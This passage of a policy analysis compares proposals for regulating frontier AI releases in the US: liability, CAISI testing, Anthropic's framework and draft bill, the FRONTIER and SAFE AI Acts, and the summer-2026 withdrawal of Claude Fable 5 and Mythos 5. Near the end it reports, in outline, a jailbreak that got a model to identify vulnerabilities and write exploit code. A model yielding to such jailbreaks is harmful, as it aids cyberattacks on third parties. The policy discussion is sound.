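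They therefore favour regulating the company. Their sample wording for a law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation applies to individual products, which take years to develop and don't change after they leave the factory. A company-wide rule could also cover things that no model-based rule would, such as carelessness with a secret training method that would let a rival state build a powerful model.

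The American state laws mix the two approaches. Compute determines whether a developer is covered, and revenue determines whether it has the heavier duties. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers can therefore train a frontier model without being a "large" developer. A spending threshold would close that gap, but it would not cover a small company that used a cheap new method to build something dangerous. Company-wide rules suit duties like security and internal controls, but a test before release has to apply to particular models, so somebody still needs to decide which ones.

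### A compulsory test with a deadline

OpenAI's blueprint would add such a test, run by CAISI, to rules like those of the three states. The test would become compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities and could recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

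The deadline stops an agency that officially can't block a release from doing so in practice by never finishing its evaluation. In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) accepted that there is value in not putting a single government censor between a company and the public. But she pointed out that the duty is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to do the evaluations, and when the agency is overloaded, models ship without a completed one.

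Suppose five developers each submit a new model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and CAISI has two teams that each need a month per model. The teams can finish 24 evaluations a year, so about six models would reach the review deadline without a finished evaluation. The number would be higher if developers released at the same time to match one another, as they often do.

Khan suggests funding CAISI to match the workload, or replacing the automatic permission with a limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but if the shortage is permanent, the extra time will run out too, so money and staff matter more. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Khan thinks the harder problem with that much funding would be hiring experts, because developers pay far more. She also questions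 OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently.

She is also concerned about the order in which Congress would act. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress can do that on the day a bill takes effect, but building an agency and agreeing on testing methods takes years. If Congress replaced the state laws first, SB 53 would no longer apply by the time the federal test worked. Congress could guard against this simply by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had shown it could meet its deadlines.

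Even when CAISI finishes on time, the developer can ignore its advice. Doing so would hurt the developer, because customers, investors and journalists could read the warning. Khan considers relying on public warnings workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, since the developer can still release the model. The warning would have more force if the developer might have to pay for the damage.

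### How liability could hold back a release

Under liability rules, a developer can release any model it chooses but must pay if the model causes harm. In principle, a developer that expects to pay will weigh that cost before release and wait if waiting is cheaper.

Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $300 million, and would cut the chance of a disaster causing $100 billion in damage from 2% to 1%. The delay prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, so it is worth having. A developer that would have to pay for all of the damage would wait. In general it waits if

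(reduction in the chance of disaster) × (chance of having to pay) × (amount it can pay) > cost of delay

Liability tends to fail on the second and third terms. If victims have only a one in four chance of proving their case, waiting saves the developer an expected $250 million, which is too little to stop it from releasing. If victims are certain to win but the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, waiting saves it only $200 million, and it again releases. Compulsory insurance would help with bankruptcy, but only up to the policy limit.

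Whether liability deters a release also depends on what the developer believes. A developer convinced that its model is harmless expects to pay nothing, however large the damages might be.

What a developer has to judge also depends on the liability standard. If it pays for any harm it causes, it has to estimate the risk itself. If it pays only when it was careless, it needs to know what a court would consider reasonable care. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the second standard. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the bill would have imposed a duty of reasonable care to avoid critical harms and let the attorney general seek damages. The 2025 state bills left out developer liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

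None of the three state laws protects developers from existing liability rules, so someone injured by a model can still sue, and the new disclosures may help them. They could use a published framework to show what precautions the company considered necessary, and a risk assessment to show what it knew. Evidence that the company ignored a CAISI warning would probably be more damaging.

OpenAI says liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and shouldn't give developers blanket protection. Khan says this states a position but doesn't set a standard, since it doesn't establish who could sue, what care a developer would owe or whether following the federal rules would count as a defence. She notes that liability usually depends on how a defendant behaved, and that tying it to the severity of the harm could leave people with smaller but significant losses without a remedy.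 Damages also can't reverse a catastrophe.

In principle, a court could also act before any harm occurs, by ordering companies to hold a model back. Plaintiffs wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, as they would with damages, and companies couldn't simply pay and carry on. But a judge would have to decide how dangerous unreleased models are, without help from a technical agency and probably with competing experts. The order would bind only the companies in the case, so other developers might be free to continue.

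### Who holds authority over the release

The four questions have different answers before and after a model reaches the public.

| | Who starts a review | Who judges the evidence | Who can stop the release | Who can lift or overturn the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer, as its framework provides | The developer; in Illinois an auditor checks compliance | The developer | The developer |
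| EU rules, before release | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer | The developer |
| EU rules, after release | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, by restricting or recalling the model | The Commission or the EU courts |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, which must submit the model | CAISI advises and the developer decides | The developer | The developer |
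| Suit for damages | An injured person, after the harm | A court | The developer, to avoid paying | The developer |
| Suit for a court order | A plaintiff | A court | The court | The same court or a higher one |

Under the Act, a developer facing a recall in Europe can also offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, and the developer might then keep the model on the market with tighter safeguards.

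## Giving a government agency the power to block a release

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model despite a government warning about it. An agency with blocking power would have legal authority to prevent, delay or reverse the release. Several bills in Congress would create such a power, but they differ a lot in what the government would have to prove before using it.

### From licensing to an aviation-style regime

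Letting a government agency block releases was a popular idea for a while in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), argued that self-regulation wouldn't be enough and discussed licences for frontier models as one way to enforce safety standards. According to CSIS, OpenAI also openly advocated licensing that year. Normally a developer can release a model unless somebody stops it, but a developer that needs a licence has to wait until the agency approves.

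Early attempts to give an agency this kind of power failed. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress that proposed an AI Safety Review Office also didn't pass.

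In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had until then asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so he feared that early rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had removed the doubt about cyberattacks, and that biological risks might soon follow. He therefore proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block or reverse a release. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

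### Anthropic's framework

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) released with the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the spending test would cover developers that spend heavily but earn too little to meet California's revenue test.

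These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. For each significantly more capable model, they would also publish a system card describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards. They would regularly bring in an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models and publish its own view of the risks.

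A government agency would review all this and could act in any of these situations:

- The developer hasn't completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards running.

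The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic is less sure how much discretion the agency should have, and offers several ways to limit it. Legislators could make the agency sue for every remedy, perhaps with provisional measures when a catastrophe is imminent. They could allow it to act only on one of the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast route to court. Depending on which options legislators combine, the framework could produce either a fairly strong regulator or quite a weak one.

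### One model under the framework

Suppose a company earns $300 million a year from AI, spends $2 billion on research and development, and trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law wouldn't apply to this model, but Anthropic's framework would.

The company finds that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. It adds filters that block requests for such help, judges the remaining risk to be low, and releases the model on 1 March with a system card. Its next risk report comes out on 1 June. The evaluator then tests the filters, finds an easy way around them, and publishes a review on 1 July concluding that the risk is significant.

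Now the agency can act. If it has to go to court, it sues and asks for a provisional order limiting access to the model. The company improves its filters, the evaluator confirms that they work, and the agency drops the case.

The public has had the model for four months by the time the evaluator publishes its review. The framework requires regular evaluation but doesn't require an evaluator to finish before each release. The agency can restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases, so the ordinary ban applies to the company's next model. This is much weaker than the essay's language about blocking releases suggests, although a developer that expects to lose its next launch has a strong reason to be careful with the current one.

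Suppose instead that the evaluator approves the filters and the agency's own scientists find the hole. If the law forbids the agency to act on its own assessment, the agency can only argue that the evaluator was unqualified or compromised, or lacked enough time or access. If none of these is true and the evaluator just made a mistake, the agency has no grounds to act. The choice of evaluator is therefore very important, and Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

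If the agency can act on a developer's own risk assessment, the developer also has an incentive to understate risks, because reporting a significant one gives the agency grounds to block the release. Penalties for misleading statements would help, but much of a risk assessment is judgement, and it is hard to prove that an optimistic judgement was dishonest.

### How far the aviation comparison goes

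A new airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design, which usually takes years. The FAA can later ground every aircraft of that type if a defect appears. Anthropic's framework includes something like the power to ground aircraft, but it has no equivalent of the initial approval because the developer can release a model without asking permission. A licensing law would be much closer to aircraft certification.

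Aviation regulators also have far better measurements. They expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such estimates with component tests and decades of accident data. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen. An AI law has to use phrases like "significant risk", and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether they apply to a given model.

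In both cases, the regulator relies on others to do much of the checking. The FAA delegates a lot of certification work to manufacturers' employees, and did so for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the United States grounded the plane for 20 months. Anthropic wants outside evaluators, which is better than relying on a company's own staff, but evaluators who depend on developers for work could still be reluctant to upset them.

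### Anthropic's draft bill and the Senate talks

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). One, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported.

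Anthropic had also been pitching a confidential draft bill of its own, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The government would also have to prove the risk in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

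Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as representing the June framework, but the draft is narrower in several ways. The framework required only a "significant" risk, while the draft requires an imminent one. The draft no longer lists automated research as a separate risk. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, but the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic later admitted that this wording wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

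Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused the company of letting tech firms dictate acceptable body counts. That is a little unfair, because the draft's threshold of 50 people comes from existing state law. But those laws use the threshold to decide what a developer must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses it to limit when the government may act. Under the draft, the government could not act against a model likely to kill 30 people.

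In the Senate, John Thune, the majority leader, was working with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

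While a court decides, the model stays available under Anthropic's draft unless the judge orders otherwise, because the government is the one that has to sue. Under the Senate's draft the company has to sue, so the model presumably stays blocked in the meantime.

Suppose the court case takes two months, during which a dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage and holding back any model costs $500 million. If the government is right about the danger with probability *p*, blocking the release before the court rules prevents an expected *p* × $2 billion of harm, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 1/4. Blocking first could therefore do more good than harm even if the government were wrong more often than not. But if the possible damage is $10 billion, blocking first prevents at most $200 million of expected harm, so it would be better to wait for the court even if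 the government were certainly right. The argument for blocking first therefore depends on reserving the power for very large potential disasters.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed mandatory audits. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by CAISI, to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk. Developers that failed to comply with the law would face civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). To get an injunction, the government would therefore have to prove that a developer broke the rules, not that its model was dangerous.

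The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the states do, in that the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

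In July the same two members introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with a detailed emergency power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a block would work like this:

1. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
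3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, based on a written finding, that lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

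The two orders together could stop a release for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. For up to 45 of those days, no court could intervene except on constitutional grounds. A developer that ignored an order would owe up to $10 million a day, which is only about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. But anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

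What the Secretary would need to prove is less clear. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the usual scale. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be present or impending, not the disaster, so almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk today would qualify, even if an attack would take a year to prepare. But a judge might well think "imminent" must mean more than that. The Secretary then couldn't stop a model whose dangers were serious but slow to materialise, as the danger from a biological weapon could easily be.

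The bill also has a weakness in its coverage. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that number but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

| Proposal | Who judges the model | What would justify a block | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | An evaluator, or the developer itself | A failure in the review process, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A court |
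| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators, then the government | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, before the block |
| Senate draft | The government | An unsafe model; details unsettled | A federal court, if the company sues |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifiers | A breach of the Act | The court asked for an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary, with or without a verifier's referral | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary after a hearing, then the courts |

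### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). H.R. 9925 is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then take control of both houses, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair his committee. Any new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

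The proposals have become stronger since the elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on 4 December. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, and her version no longer overrides stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to aircraft certification.

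The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. Its sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

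### Whether officials could judge the models

Amodei acknowledges an old argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does little to address this concern. It creates the office in charge through a one-sentence definition that mentions an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary. This official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for which changes to a model count as substantial. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to establish the office.

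Supporters reply that private specialists would do most of the work. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, published in Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bill uses these specialists' expertise and greater capacity. Commerce would only license them and intervene when a risk was imminent.

This reduces the burden on officials but leaves them with difficult tasks. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether the tests each verifier proposed were adequate. In an emergency, the Secretary would need to tell a sound warning from a mistaken one within days. There may also be few good verifiers to license at first, since Anthropic concedes that a mature independent evaluation ecosystem doesn't yet exist.

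Some safety groups don't want private organisations or developers to have this much influence over the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in asking for binding standards set by the government. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to that. It would give officials direct experience of the models, probably the best way to build expertise, but only if the government can hire enough specialists.

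### Delay and the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, derided such a regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The worry about delays is reasonable if every model needs a licence. In the earlier example, an agency receives 30 models a year and can evaluate 24, so 6 would be waiting after one year and 12 after two. At two evaluations a month, a model submitted then would wait six months for its evaluation to start, and by that time its developer might have a better model ready.

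The comparison is a weaker argument against a power to block only for violations or emergencies. An overloaded agency with that power would miss dangerous models rather than delay safe ones. Congress can reduce both problems by adding staff or exempting minor updates from review, but it still has to choose which mistake an understaffed agency will make. A licence is easier to justify if dangerous models are common or their harm is irreversible, while an emergency power makes more sense if most releases are harmless and officials can spot the exceptions.

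Days after President Trump asked developers to submit models for voluntary testing, Sam Altman urged members of Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for federal approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He wanted the department to hire more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

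The distinction between testing and approval matters because a mistaken warning may make a developer lose some customers, while a mistaken order stops its release. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence for an order, but not much of a reason to rule out orders altogether. If the government's scientists are good enough to find a catastrophic danger, opponents of such orders have to explain why the developer should be free to disregard it. An emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's also falls between Altman's two categories, since a developer wouldn't need approval to release a model but the government could still stop it.

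### Political favouritism

The power to block a release can also be used to hurt a company. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides. The Secretary is a political appointee who must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice, and who also chooses the officer who hears the developer's first appeal. Forty-five days without access to a court could be very expensive for a company about to launch a product ahead of a rival, even if it eventually won.

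The bill has safeguards. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days, publish final orders with reasons, and lift an order once the danger has passed. The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers may value this limit most, after the federal government's improvised interventions in summer 2026. But an administration might still get around it by giving another reason, such as a foreign-policy concern.

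Anthropic's limits would go further, because an agency that needs a finding from an evaluator can't easily invent one. But that requirement would also stop honest officials from acting on a danger the evaluator missed. Requiring quick approval from a judge seems a better compromise, since it restrains a vindictive official without making the evaluator's opinion final.

These protections all deal with orders the government issues. An administration can also favour a company by leaving its dangerous model alone while acting against a competitor's. Under Anthropic's framework, the competitor could challenge the unequal treatment in court, but members of the public would have no obvious way to demand an order under either proposal. Publishing evaluators' findings would help, because officials would have to explain why they had ignored a serious warning.

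### Capture and the advantage of large firms

Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Frontier AI has several of the usual conditions for it. There are few companies, they know more than the regulator, and they can offer its staff much better-paid jobs. They also help write the rules, as Anthropic's draft bill shows.

Capture could take the form of lenient reviews or of rules that keep out newcomers. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. This is 2% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion, but only 0.1% for one that spends $20 billion. A large company might therefore support strict rules because they hurt its smaller rivals more. However, the leading developers' positions don't fit this explanation well. OpenAI is one of the largest and has lobbied against compulsory approval, while Anthropic's draft is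 narrower than its framework, so newcomers would have less to fear from it too.

Verifiers can become captured too. The FRONTIER Act requires them to prove that they are independent of the industry, and requires a yearly report on whether they still are. It also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the job without some protection, but it means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence, and the officials who would have to revoke it are the ones who approved the verifier's methods.

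The usual answer to the worry about small companies is to exempt them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. The emergency power would still cover every developer above the compute threshold. But if a smaller company trained a dangerous model, no verifier would refer it to the Secretary, who would have to learn of the danger from the company's reports, a whistleblower or government tests.

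## The United States interventions of summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control letter to get Anthropic to take its newest models offline, and an informal request to get OpenAI to hold back a release. It did this although Congress had never passed a law for reviewing AI models. Both restrictions ended within three weeks.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days, or until 1 August, to design a voluntary review with three parts:

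1. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

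Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts.

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

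The final order expressly rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence or any other requirement for permission. Trump probably couldn't have created one by order anyway. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that he would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order still creates a government test of whether a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory regime would need. The test covers only cyberattacks, however, and not biological weapons or loss of control.

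The ban on licensing is also narrower than it looks, because it applies only to powers created by that section of the order. A later clause preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. So when the Commerce Department used export-control law ten days later to require Anthropic to get a licence, Anthropic couldn't rely on the order to stop it.

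### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

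Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that he was already following the more advanced Mythos model because large banks planned to use it. Axios' sources said the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

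Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

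Anthropic added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable for now and that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the department's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He named CAISI as the office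 that does such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

The jailbreak's importance depends mainly on how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Code that exploits a minor, known flaw adds little, whereas access to all of Mythos' abilities could add a lot. The government didn't publish its reasons when it acted, so outsiders had to decide whether to believe the company, which was defending its product, or officials, who were defending their decision.

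### How the models came back

On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations the government had approved, including some that run critical infrastructure, and to their foreign employees. It also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, so the more powerful model returned first.

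Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the standoff lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The main known change was a new classifier, which Anthropic developed while working with the government. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8. The classifier addressed the reported problem but didn't settle how bad a jailbreak has to be before the government should act. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, one person familiar with the dispute said that an agreed severity scale might have prevented the export controls.

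### How an export-control letter can stop a domestic product

Export controls normally restrict what American companies send abroad. Three features of the law and the product turned them into a way to switch off a model at home:

1. The Commerce Department can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It doesn't have to publish a rule first.
2. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
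3. A public AI service has foreign users everywhere and usually doesn't know who they are.

If a service has 100 million foreign users and quickly builds a nationality check that blocks 99.9% of them, it would still let in 100,000 people. Each of them could put the company in breach of the letter, so shutting the service down is much safer.

The Commerce Department never forbade Americans to use Fable, so a developer that could reliably verify nationality might have kept serving them. Verifying nationality would be expensive, and many customers would dislike having to show a passport to use a chatbot, but it would make this kind of letter much less powerful.

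The department has often used these "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are quick to issue. Kessler said they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and Anthropic's letter didn't go through an interagency review.

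Such a letter had never been used to cut off every foreigner's access to an AI service, and the legal basis for doing so looks weak. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but its restrictions covered foreign nationals from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown also points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress is considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department may not have that power now.

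Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible response that access to Fable could amount to handing over the technology itself. A foreign company could send Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this response unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes the finished version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to Fable an export.

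The government's case is stronger for employees who work directly with a model's weights, since the weights are the technology. It may be weaker for open-weight models, because the export rules exempt software already widely available to the public. Commerce might therefore have no authority over weights a developer has already published.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Any developer that receives a similar letter may therefore have to decide whether to comply without knowing if the letter is lawful.

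### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After OpenAI showed officials what the model could do, they asked the company to start with a small group of partners, and it shared the partners' names with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Sam Altman announced the change, calling it "bad news".

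Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this to become "the long-term default" (*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, RANE, 2026). After further work with the government, it released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

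News reports described this as the administration giving OpenAI a green light. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That is legally reasonable, since officials had no power to approve models and had only made a request. But OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and it didn't launch widely until the government was satisfied.

The distinction matters because a developer can challenge an order in court, but would find it much harder to challenge its own decision to agree to a request. The government also doesn't have to explain a request or defend it with evidence. If it can get the same delay by asking, it has little reason to use a formal power that comes with hearings and deadlines.

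Kessler connected the two cases fairly explicitly in July. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In the two-developer example, this threat works like an expected fine. Even if a letter is unlikely, losing a flagship product for weeks is costly enough that a developer would find a request hard to refuse.

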